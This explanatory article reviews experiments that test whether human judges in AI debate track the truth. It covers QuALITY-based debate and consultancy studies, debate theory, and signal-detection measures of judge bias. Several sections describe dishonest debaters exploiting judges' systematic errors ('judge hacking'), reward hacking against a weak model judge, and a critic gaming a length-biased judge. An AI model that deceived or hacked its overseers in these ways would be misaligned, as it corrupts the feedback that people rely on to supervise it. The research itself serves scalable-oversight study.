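# Experimental methods for testing whether human judges in AI debate track the truth

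## Why AI debate depends on the people who judge it

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, usually a person, reads the exchange and decides who won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as one approach to what researchers now call scalable oversight, which means giving correct feedback to a system that knows more than the people giving it. The usual way to train a language model on human preferences is to show people its answers and reward the ones they like. This fails when people can't tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one. Debate gives the judge help, because each debater has a strong incentive to point out the other's errors.

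### From question to reward

In AI debate, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements up to a limit, and the judge picks a winner in a zero-sum game. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The Alaska side objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the Bali side replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge had thought of neither point and can now decide, even though the debate left out many other considerations, such as the beaches. The hope is that strong debaters pick the line of argument that decides the question, so that one path through the possible arguments is evidence about all the rest.

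In training, the verdict becomes a reward, a number that the learning algorithm pushes the model to increase. The model debates itself repeatedly, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go by playing itself, and each verdict strengthens whatever in the model produced the winning statements. The reward depends on what the judge came to believe, whether or not it is true. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues also suggest training a second model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. The habits of the people whose verdicts trained that second model would then influence the reward even in debates that no human judges.

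In the original game, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Experimenters usually assign the answers instead, giving the correct one to an "honest" debater and an incorrect one to a "dishonest" debater, whatever either of them believes. The reasoning is that if the honest debater beats every possible dishonest debater, then honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained to play well should end up honest.

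### Why no theorem settles the premise

AI debate depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, a dishonest debater loses to a competent opponent, and training pushes both sides towards the truth. For any class of questions where it is false, the same training produces skilled deceivers. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question. Later that year, Leike and colleagues (2018) asked in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* whether the same assumption holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

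The 2018 paper contains a theorem that is easy to overinterpret. It replaces the human judge with a computer program *H* that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means that its running time stays manageable as questions get bigger. If *H* answers questions alone, it can solve the problems in the class P. If *H* only has to check an argument *x* that a powerful debater supplies for a question *q*, it can solve problems of the form ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), which make up the class NP. With an opponent who may reply with any *y*, the form becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*). If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, the class becomes PSPACE, which contains every problem solvable with a manageable amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

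One example shows how debate can let a judge settle a question far beyond the judge's own reach. Alice claims to know how many primes there are below some enormous number, and she must also state the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until they disagree about whether one particular number is prime. The judge only has to do some addition and one primality check.

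But this proof assumes a judge who never errs at the bottom step. Irving and colleagues prove that one can choose a suitable judge for any problem in PSPACE, but we can't choose how well people reason. They call the complexity results only analogies and list several ways a human judge could fall short. People are prone to belief bias, which means rating an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. A judge may also have to check an inference full of unfamiliar terms, or follow a debate of a hundred statements while able to hold only three in mind at once.

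In each of these cases, the honest debater may have made exactly the right point, but it doesn't help. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) state in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as one. Refuting a lie therefore depends on whether the debaters are capable enough to find the flaw and on whether the judge then sees it, which is a matter of psychology.

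### Irving and Askell's questions for social scientists

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) concluded that researchers should study the judges. They first ask how well randomly chosen, untrained people judge debates. They then ask whether researchers can identify good judges, preferably with a filter that doesn't require knowing the right answers, and whether skill in one subject carries over to others. This last question is important because debate is meant for questions without known answers, so judges who have proved reliable only on questions with known answers would need to carry that skill over. They also ask whether practice or instruction improves judges, which kinds of question people judge well, and whether groups do better than individuals.

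Irving and Askell also wanted to know which rules for the debaters make judging easier. Perhaps people judge better when debaters must stick to calm factual statements and worse when debaters stir up strong emotion. The researchers note that the opposite could be true, which is a fair reason to run the experiment. Their model for the whole programme is Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, which found amateurs who for years predicted world events better than many professionals. They hoped to find or train "superjudges" in the same way.

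These questions rest on the idea that debate amplifies the strengths and weaknesses of its judges. In a 2018 talk at EA Global London, Askell described a judge who learns that a decision was biased, dislikes being biased, and corrects it, so that the next round of training starts from a better signal. A judge who is happy to have the bias confirmed makes the signal worse. If debate works this way, there is some threshold of judging ability above which it improves on the judge's own judgment and below which it makes that judgment worse. The 2019 paper acknowledges that this is only intuition, and that the threshold might differ from question to question or might not exist, with a wide range of ability where the effect is unclear.

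In 2019 no AI system could sustain a serious debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play both debaters and the judge. Human debaters are suitable because the experiment tests whether a person can see through a well-made false argument, which a skilled human can write. Irving and Askell ask whether, for a given task and judge, the *winning* debate strategy is honest. If the debaters are chosen at random, honesty may win only because none of them has practised lying. Experts in a subject, they point out, may be practised only at telling the truth about it.

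Their own informal trials revealed a different problem. In a debate about theoretical computer science, the layperson who followed the whole exchange believed the liar because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. In the next debate, they let the judge ask questions throughout, and every judge, including several who only read the transcript, identified the honest side. Two anecdotes can't establish a success rate, but the first shows that a judge can go wrong without any brilliant deception.

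Debate experiments no longer need human debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, write both sides of the debates in experiments with 507 human participants.

### Being right and following the truth

Counting correct verdicts is the obvious way to score a judge, but it can be badly misleading. Suppose the honest debater happens to speak first in 70 of 100 debates. Judge A always believes the first speaker, while Judge B weighs the arguments and gets 70% of debates right in either order. Both score 70. If the same debates were run again with the speaking order reversed, Judge A would score 30 and Judge B would still score 70.

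| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, honest side first in 70 of 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Correct, same debates with the order reversed | 30 | 70 |
| Chance of choosing the first speaker when that speaker is honest | 100% | 70% |
| Chance of choosing the first speaker when that speaker is dishonest | 100% | 30% |

Truth-tracking is the degree to which a verdict depends on which answer is true: had the other answer been true, the verdict would have been different. The bottom two rows measure it. For Judge A the difference between them is zero, so the verdict carries no information about the truth at all. For Judge B it is 40 percentage points, and for a perfect judge it would be 100. (Signal detection theory has a more careful version of this, which separates a judge's sensitivity from response bias.)

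If the correct answers in a set of questions tend to be longer, or to match what the judge already believed, the judge can score well without weighing the arguments. Speaking order is the simplest example of this problem. Irving and colleagues foresaw that going first or second might give a debater an advantage, and suggested having both debaters make their statements simultaneously, or running every debate twice with the order swapped.

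Human judges can track the truth in an experiment for reasons that won't hold when the debaters are machines. Irving and Askell describe a game in which two people debate whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal a single pixel to the judge. They noticed that the judge could ruin the game by giving each debater fifteen seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible, because the liar would stumble where the honest player would not. The verdict would then depend on which answer was true, but only through a sign of strain that a machine has no reason to show. Experimenters want the verdict to follow the truth because of what the arguments contain.

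### Errors that a debater can learn to exploit

Judge B is still wrong 30% of the time, and how much that matters depends on the kind of error. Random errors, such as those a judge makes when tired or after misreading a sentence, differ between judges, so they cancel out when there are enough judges. They also do limited damage in training, since the honest side still collects more reward over many debates. Systematic errors are ones that many judges make in the same direction, so adding judges doesn't remove them. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists possible systematic errors from decades of psychology research: people's numerical estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, irrelevant alternatives shift their preferences between options, and they stop searching once something looks good enough.

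Training debaters to win makes judges' errors more dangerous because it rewards debaters for exploiting them. Suppose judges are wrong on 5% of ordinary questions. If those errors are random, a dishonest debater wins one debate in twenty, and honesty is a far better strategy. But if the errors all occur in one kind of argument, such as those about conditional probability, a debater who can steer each dispute onto that topic wins nearly every time, even though the judges' error rate on ordinary questions is still 5%. The learning algorithm can find this strategy without a theory of human psychology, by trying variations and repeating those that win.

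Geoffrey Irving, by then at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), set out the general form of this problem in *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ. This distribution could be the questions people normally meet or the ones that trained debaters put in front of them, and the two may be very different. Debaters could concentrate on strange questions that fall almost entirely within the fraction ε that people get wrong, so a low error rate on ordinary questions is not enough to ensure safety. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues similarly that when people review research done by AI agents, optimisation pressure concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

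This failure is usually called judge hacking, a term Carro and colleagues use for AI systems learning to exploit their judges' biases. A debater that does this wins through the judge's systematic errors rather than by being right.

The same pattern appeared on a small scale in 2018, when Irving and colleagues had an image classifier judge handwritten digits from only six pixels. With random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. The mistakes with random pixels were scattered across the digits, but the successful lies in debate clustered on 8 and 9 (a 5 passes easily for an 8, and a 4 for a 9). Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because debaters could reveal only non-black pixels, so the honest side could not show blackness where an 8 would need a stroke.

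There is now evidence from trained language models too, though again with an AI judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging whether each solution was correct. When the solver trained without an opponent, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic who argued against each solution kept the judge reliable for much longer. In preliminary runs, however, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead models to hack the judge unless the rules restrict the players.

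In both cases the rules mattered as much as the judge, and AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda is built around a similar idea. The agenda assumes that human raters have idiosyncratic priors, limited attention and moral blind spots, and that the model under training knows more about the task than they do. It treats the remaining problem as one of mechanism design, which means choosing rules so that self-interested players produce a good outcome. Designers could weight verdicts by the judges' confidence, pool several judges, let them talk to each other first, give them more time, or let them question the model. Debate is another option on the list, which AISI credits Irving and Askell with inspiring, and AISI also wants human trials of particular debate rules such as cross-examination. Irving and Askell had asked whether people are good enough as judges, while AISI asks which arrangement of fallible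 people and weaker AI assistants would be. Either way, testing has to begin with questions whose answers the experimenters already know, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the arrangement had worked.

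## The basic experiment: a known answer, an uninformed judge and a comparison

Most questions with known answers make poor debates. If the judge already knows the answer, the verdict will be right whatever the debaters write. If the wrong answer is implausible, nobody can defend it. If a single sentence of evidence settles the matter, there is nothing to argue about. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ask for hard questions with a known true answer and a plausible false one, where the full case for the true answer is too long to fit into the debate. They take this requirement from Irving and Askell.

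### Questions from a reading test

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers built four experiments with human judges on the same reading test, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). Its multiple-choice questions, written by people who had read the whole text, cover English texts that average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The answers can be found in the texts, but not reliably by skimming. Overall human accuracy was 93.5%, while people working under tight time limits could answer only half of the questions.

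Michael's group used only the science-fiction stories in the test, because general knowledge doesn't help with a made-up plot. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did the same in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They kept a question only if every reader with unlimited time answered it correctly, those readers agreed that it was answerable and unambiguous, and fewer than half of the readers with 45 seconds answered it correctly. The debate used two of each question's four options: the correct one and the "best distractor", the wrong option that readers considered the best decoy.

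The fictional plots kept prior knowledge out. Michael and colleagues asked judges for a probability before each debate, and in 91% of debates it was between 45% and 55%. But people have some view on most questions that matter to them, and this design can't show how well debate works when judges start with an opinion.

A good decoy matters even more when a language model has to defend it. Khan and colleagues found that models often conceded when they had to argue for a false answer on other tests, such as mathematics problems, and attributed this to training that favours honesty. If the dishonest debater concedes, the judge gets a perfect score, but the experiment hasn't tested the judge's ability to find the truth. The models conceded less on questions about long stories, which usually contain a few lines that make the wrong answer look right.

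The answer key can also be wrong. After each debate, Michael and colleagues had the debaters rate the official answer. The debaters rated it completely arguable 10% of the time and leaned towards wrong another 3%. The researchers estimate from these ratings that even an ideal judge would agree with the key only about 92.5% of the time. Judges scored by picking the option the question writer had marked correct, so on a badly worded question they had to guess what the writer was thinking.

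### Hidden texts, missing expertise and stronger debaters

The judge also has to know less than the debaters, or there is no gap in knowledge for the debate to make up for. Hiding the story from the judge is the cleanest way to create this gap, because the experimenter knows exactly what the judge lacks.

Hiding a story from the judge also creates only a mild kind of ignorance. Irving and Askell, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, write that people may fail to answer a question correctly on their own because they are biased, lack specialised knowledge, or cannot do all the computation it takes. A hidden story reproduces only the missing knowledge, which any judge could acquire in an hour of reading. The judge understands the decisive paragraph once the honest debater quotes it, but a layperson who sees the decisive measurement in a dispute about protein chemistry may still have no idea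 why it is decisive. Michael and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to larger gaps in knowledge, or to debaters who reason and persuade better than the judge.

Experimenters can get closer to that situation by choosing subjects that the judge hasn't studied. Carro and colleagues wrote questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and had a language model debate them in front of non-experts. The resulting gap in knowledge is more like the one debate is supposed to bridge, but it is harder to control. Some judges will have read about the topic, others will have a hunch, and nobody can say exactly how much more the debater knows. For their model judges, Carro's group used benchmark rankings to show that the debater was stronger, a measure they call limited.

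The debaters can also be more capable than the judge without having read anything extra. Khan and colleagues tried this with models as judges before they settled on hidden texts. The weaker Claude 2 judged GPT-4's debates on questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and did no better than when it answered alone. When GPT-4 was both debater and judge, debate did worse than simpler methods on every test but one. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the debaters didn't know enough to make a persuasive case. The researchers think a judge with the same information as the debaters can ignore the debate, whereas a judge without the story has to rely on it. That is a fair reason to hide the story, but it also means they chose the only one of the three settings where debate had helped.

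Questions of value don't fit any of these designs because they have no answer key. Irving and Askell think a right answer can still exist, and define it as the answer a person would give with all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think and help in avoiding their own biases. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Experimenters can't look that answer up, and Irving and Askell expect people to go on disagreeing even in those conditions. They mention one case that comes close to having a key. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, who decides how much to give back. The correct amount may depend on the community, and researchers could establish it by asking earlier players how much one *should* return. A debate about that amount would have a checkable answer, but it would test whether judges can discover a group's norm, not whether debate improves their own moral judgment.

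### Verified quotations

Because the judge can't read the story, a dishonest debater could invent a different plot without the judge finding out. To prevent this, Khan and colleagues gave debaters a quotation tool that compares each quotation with the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and marks exact matches as verified and everything else as unverified. They told judges to trust only verified quotations. Michael and colleagues showed verified quotations in yellow and let each debater quote up to 250 characters in a 750-character turn. Together, the two debaters could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story per round. By the end of an average debate between people, the judge had seen only 3.5% of the story.

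A verified quotation can still mislead, because the tool confirms only that the words are in the story, and the debater chooses where the quotation starts and stops. Most real disputes have no comparable tool, and Khan's group expect that debates in other fields will need other kinds of evidence, such as experimental data in physics.

### What to compare debate with

To interpret an accuracy of 88%, we need to know how well the same people would do without a debate. The simplest comparison is to give the judge no help. In a test by Khan and colleagues, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Evidently, some of the questions contain hints to the right answer. This figure comes from a separate run with 24 questions, so subtracting it from the debate result gives only a rough measure of the benefit. Carro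 and colleagues avoid a separate group by asking each judge to answer before and after the debate. This measures change in the same person, although judges might be reluctant to drop an answer they have just given.

At the other end, experimenters need to know how well judges would do with the full text. Khan's group never ran this condition with people. They borrowed a figure of 89% from readers of QuALITY's hard questions, and treat it as a lower bound because their own filter was stricter. For their model judges they combine the floor and the ceiling into one number, the performance gap recovered:

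(accuracy with debate − accuracy without help) ÷ (accuracy with the full text − accuracy without help)

For model judges, debate recovered about 60% of the gap. For human judges, the same calculation gives 97% (28 ÷ 29) if the ceiling is 89%, or 70% (28 ÷ 40) if the ceiling is 100%. Nobody measured the human ceiling, so it is unclear whether debate almost replaces reading the story or falls well short of it.

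Debate is usually compared with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, the judge questions a consultant who argues for one answer unopposed. The experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half of the time so that the judge starts with even odds, as in a debate, where each answer has a debater. A judge who always believes the consultant then scores 50%, rather than the 100% they would score if consultants were always right. Consultants get twice a debater's word limit so that the judge sees as much text per round as in a debate.

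The even split has a large effect on how good debate looks. Let *q* be the share of consultants who argue for the correct answer, *h* the judge's accuracy with an honest consultant and *d* the accuracy with a dishonest one. Then

consultancy accuracy = *q* × *h* + (1 − *q*) × *d*

In the experiment by Michael's group, dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time, so *d* was 60%. Overall accuracy was 74%, which puts *h* at about 88% if the sessions split evenly. Debate scored 84%, ten points better. But suppose the consultants had been honest six times out of seven. With the same *h* and *d*, consultancy would also have scored 84%, and with honest consultants 95% of the time it would have scored almost 87% and beaten debate. (This is only a rough guide, since judges who knew that the consultant was usually right would trust it more and fall for more of the lies.)

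The ten points therefore don't estimate what debate would add to an assistant that is right most of the time. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case version of training on human ratings, in which a model has learned to sound right whether or not it is. For that worry, *d* is the relevant number, and a usually honest adviser makes *d* harder to see without improving it. Fabien Roger's "open consultancy" (2024), which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites, lets the AI choose which answer to argue for, so the model rather than the experimenter determines how often that answer is wrong.

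Judges' accuracy in consultancy also depends on how well the consultant lies. With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer but only 74% if it argued for the right one. Judges could tell it was lying because it lied so clumsily, but they were unsure when it was honest. An experimenter can therefore make debate look better or worse by comparison just by changing the consultant.

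### Who judges what, and in what order

Carro and colleagues gave each judge a single debate, so that nothing a judge learned from one debate could affect the next. But these judges had no practice, whereas a person whose verdicts train an AI system would get a lot. Repeated judging is also much cheaper. Khan's group got 953 verdicts from 21 people, about 45 each. These verdicts are not independent, however, because one gullible judge affects dozens of them. Michael and colleagues had the same problem and reran their comparison with a statistical model that allows for differences between judges. Debate still beat consultancy, with a p-value of 0.0487, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05.

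Judges who take part in more than one debate must not see the same story twice, since quotations from one debate could help them in the next. This rule left Khan and colleagues with only 200 usable questions for human judges. They also gave judges no feedback after the initial training, to limit learning during the experiment. Michael's group instead revealed the correct answer after every debate, because they wanted to see how well judges and debaters could do once they had adapted to each other.

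Judges may favour whichever answer comes first, so Khan's group randomised the order for human judges and had model judges decide each debate twice, once with each order. Human judges showed little of this bias when they read a debate and noticeably more when they had only the question.

Timing can leak information too. If debaters take turns, the second one can adapt to what the first has written. Michael and colleagues had both debaters write their opening statements simultaneously, partly so that a dishonest debater couldn't build a story around the honest one's account. The judge saw neither statement until both were finished, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write theirs. The debaters then took turns, which made the argument easier to follow. Khan's group kept every round simultaneous, as did Carro and colleagues, who cited evidence that judges favour whoever speaks second.

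### Two experiments in which arguments didn't help

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges 90 seconds with the full passage on screen. The judges were 194 workers from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Fourteen freelance writers had prepared a short argument for each answer, with one to three excerpts from the passage as evidence. A writer earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times larger if that answer was wrong. The arguments were independent of each other and included no rebuttals.

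Judges answered questions with the passage alone, with the passage and the excerpts, or with the passage, the excerpts and the arguments. The excerpts improved accuracy, but adding the arguments didn't improve it further. For about half of the questions, the wrong option had fooled hurried readers and was the one careful readers considered the best distractor. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the passage alone, 73.3% with excerpts and 71.7% with excerpts and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the rest of the questions.

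One reason may be that some workers ignored the arguments. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 said they had done so, either from the start or after finding the arguments too misleading. Those who said they read the arguments were no more accurate than those who said they ignored them. Judges were also 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in its argument.

Later that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added rebuttals, whose absence had been an obvious weakness. Ten professional writers wrote counter-arguments to the existing arguments. The researchers tried out 32 judges, kept the better half, and gave them up to five minutes per judgment and the option to abstain. Judges who saw only the passage and excerpts were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When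 they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%.

The difference isn't statistically significant, and it shrank when the researchers gave judges a stronger incentive to abstain. Bad writing doesn't seem to be the explanation, because the sample of arguments the researchers rated averaged more than 7 out of 10, with higher ratings for the correct side. Sixteen judges are too few to rule out a small benefit, but the data contain no evidence of one.

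### Human debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues changed nearly everything except the reading test. Their 19 participants served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with experience in Jewish legal argument. Judges never saw the story, could question the debaters after each round, and decided when to stop. Each judge's score was

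log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who is certain and right scores 0 before the penalty for length, one who says 50% scores −1, and one who gives the truth only a 10% chance scores −3.3. Over many debates, judges do best under this rule by reporting what they really believe.

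| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

The difference between human debate and human consultancy is statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), but the difference between the two GPT-4 conditions is not. A judge who answered 50% at the start and ended the session would have scored −1, and the average judge scored higher than that only in human debates. In the other conditions, judges were usually right but lost more points through confident mistakes and long sessions than they gained.

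The researchers then looked at what had gone wrong in each mistaken verdict. In 52% of the mistakes in consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the mistakes in debate, the honest debater had overlooked evidence that would have helped, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could reply. Each percentage is based on only about 25 mistakes. The researchers conclude that more skilful debaters should improve debate and make consultancy worse. The table fits this if people are more skilful than GPT-4, but the two also differ in other ways. For example, 35% of what GPT-4 quoted in debates had already been quoted, compared with 3% for people.

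The conditions also started at different times, with debates between people in February 2023, consultancy in June and GPT-4 in July, while participants joined and left. By the time consultancy started, the judges had months of practice at judging debates and none at judging consultants, which may have helped debate. They also had more practice overall, which may have helped consultancy. The reanalysis that allows for differences between judges doesn't remove this problem, because it can't show how the same judge would have performed in February.

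### Model debaters, and more persuasive ones

Khan and colleagues again hid the story from the judges and had GPT-4-Turbo play both debaters. They recruited 30 judges and selected 21 based on how often they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. Irving and Askell had hoped for this kind of filter, since it can be applied without knowing the right answers. After five weeks of practice, the judges decided 47 new questions. Each debate had three rounds, and each debater could use up to 150 words per round.

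People were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% in the separate run without help. With debate, 67% of their mistakes happened because the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly.

The experiment also tested whether letting judges ask questions affects their accuracy. The same judges questioned the debaters between rounds in some debates and only read a finished transcript in others. They were equally accurate in both. The researchers found this surprising, because questions allow judges to steer the debate towards whatever they are unsure about.

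The finding in the paper's title concerns what happens as debaters become more persuasive. To vary persuasiveness, Khan's group used best-of-*N* sampling. A debater drafts *N* arguments, and another model, which hasn't read the story either, picks the one most likely to convince the judge. They ran a tournament among 20 debaters that combined different models with this and a related method, and gave each debater an Elo rating, as chess players have. With ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first debater should win a share of

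1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

of its debates against the second. Nobody needs to know the right answers to calculate these ratings, because they depend only on whom the judge believed. Even so, when the researchers had each debater argue against a copy of itself, judges were more accurate with the higher-rated ones. Persuasiveness had helped the honest side more than the dishonest side. Among consultants the effect went the other way: the more persuasive they were, the more often the judge was wrong.

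These trends come from model judges. The only check with human judges was small, with 519 verdicts covering two weaker debaters. GPT-4-Turbo was rated 141, while a version of Claude 2.1 had 79 and a version of GPT-3.5 had −60, so by the formula GPT-4-Turbo should beat GPT-3.5 about 76% of the time. Human judges were less accurate with both weaker debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo, as the theory predicts, although the questions were different. But they did about equally well with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, despite their large rating difference. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that people and models find different things persuasive.

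Persuasiveness may also partly reflect skill at quoting. The stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, and quoting more of the story makes it harder to lie. Picking the best of 16 drafts is also mild pressure compared with training a model over many thousands of debates. All of these models had already been trained in ways that favoured honesty, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the method would work with deceptive models.

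### Why the later experiments succeeded

It's tempting to credit the success to whichever improvement one likes best, but too many things changed at once.

| | Parrish and colleagues, single turn | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | up to 5 minutes | quotations only | quotations only |
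| Exchange | none | one counter-argument | open-ended, 2.7 rounds on average | three rounds |
| Questions from the judge | no | no | yes | in half of the conditions |
| Judges | 194 crowd workers | 16 selected freelancers | 19 participants, mostly student debaters | 21 selected and practised judges |
| Comparison for debate | excerpts without arguments | excerpts without arguments | consultancy | consultancy and no help |

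Michael and colleagues suggest that questions from the judge helped, but Khan's judges did just as well without asking any, so questions aren't necessary, at least with that kind of debater. Michael's group also suggest that length helped, because a debater who may always face another rebuttal has a reason not to lie. Yet Khan's debates stopped after three rounds and still worked, and in a separate test Khan's model judges were most accurate after only one or two. The judges' experience could matter more. Both successful experiments used practised judges, but neither included novices, so we can't tell how much the practice contributed.

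Parrish's judges already had verified quotations, since the excerpts came straight from the passage. Parrish's group gave the excerpts to judges in both conditions, so any benefit of the excerpts cancelled out and only the effect of the arguments remained. The later experiments made an important change by comparing debate with consultancy or with nothing. No human judge in them saw both sides' quotations without the arguments, so the benefit of the quotations counted in favour of debate.

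Quotations may have provided most of the benefit. When Khan and colleagues surveyed their judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. In a test with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, removing the quotations lowered accuracy, but removing the arguments raised it, because free prose helped the dishonest side. This agrees with what Parrish's group had found with people. Debate could still explain the benefit, since an opponent will quote a damaging paragraph that a consultant can leave out. On this view, debate works by bringing out the evidence, and the reasoning around the evidence matters less than one would expect. An experiment that gave human judges only the quotations would test this directly.

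Hiding the story from judges is still the most plausible single explanation. A judge who can search the passage can make much progress towards the answer without help, and in 90 seconds may do better by searching than by reading two strangers' arguments. Michael and colleagues favour this explanation among others. But none of the four experiments hid the story from some judges and showed it to others while keeping everything else the same.

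Later work has tested other kinds of gap. Carro and colleagues report that in a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, model judges did not consistently do better with debate than by answering directly when there was no hidden text. They also cite Elasky and colleagues (2026), who found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Rahman and colleagues (2025) and then Carro's group used human judges and replaced the fictional stories with real subjects on which people already have beliefs. In Carro's experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. This suggests that people can benefit from debate without a hidden text, though their final accuracy was far below the 88% that Khan's judges reached.

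## Measuring whether verdicts follow the truth

As the example of Judge A showed, a judge's accuracy depends partly on how often the first speaker is right. Let *H* be the rate at which a judge chooses the first speaker when that speaker is right, and *F* the rate when that speaker is wrong. If the first speaker is right in a share *p* of the debates, then

accuracy = *p* × *H* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *F*)

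For Judge A, who always believes the first speaker, *H* and *F* are both 100%, so accuracy is simply *p*. The difference *H* − *F*, the measure of truth-tracking from that example, doesn't depend on *p*. If the first speaker is right in exactly half of the debates, the formula becomes

accuracy = ½ + (*H* − *F*)/2

and accuracy is a fair measure of truth-tracking. Khan and colleagues made an equivalent correction for consultancy. They had assigned the consultant's answer at random for each verdict, which left some judges with more honest consultants than others. They therefore calculated each judge's accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants and averaged the two.

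### Sensitivity and bias

Balanced accuracy still doesn't show why a judge goes wrong. If the first speaker is right in half of the debates, the two judges below are both right 67% of the time.

| | *H* | *F* | Accuracy | Sensitivity *d*′ | Bias *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge C | 67% | 33% | 67% | 0.62 | 0 |
| Judge D | 96% | 62% | 67% | 1.0 | −1.0 |

Judge C has no preference for either position but finds it hard to tell a true case from a false one. Judge D is better at this but loses much of the benefit by favouring whoever speaks first. Without this preference, Judge D's accuracy would rise to 76%. To improve, Judge C needs better arguments or more knowledge.

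The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception. In *Flowers in the Attic*, for example, people looked for faces and flowers in images of visual noise. Someone who readily says "present" will find most of the faces but will also report many that aren't there. The theory separates this readiness from the ability to tell whether a face is there. It assumes that each image leaves an impression of some strength, that random noise alters this strength, and that people say "present" when it exceeds their own threshold.

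In a debate, the judge compares two impressions and picks a side. The formulas are

*d*′ = [*z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)]/√2

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]/2

where *z* turns a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that *z*(50%) = 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) about −1. Sensitivity, *d*′, is how much stronger an impression the true side makes on average, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The √2 is there because the difference between two noisy impressions varies √2 times as much as one impression does. A *d*′ of 0 means that the judge can't tell the sides apart. A *d*′ of 1 gives about 76% correct if the judge has no bias, a figure that also appears in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*. A negative *c* means a preference for the first speaker, and a positive *c* a preference for the second.

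In consultancy, *H* and *F* are the shares of honest and dishonest consultants whom judges believe, and *d*′ is *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), without the √2, because the judge forms only one impression. A negative *c* here means that judges believe too readily. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges believed about 88% of honest human consultants and 40% of dishonest ones, which gives a *d*′ of 1.43 and a *c* of −0.46. With GPT-4 as the consultant, the rates were 74% and 13%, so *d*′ was 1.77 and *c* was +0.24. Judges were therefore too trusting of people and too suspicious of GPT-4, which can't be seen from the accuracies alone (74% with people and 80% with GPT-4).

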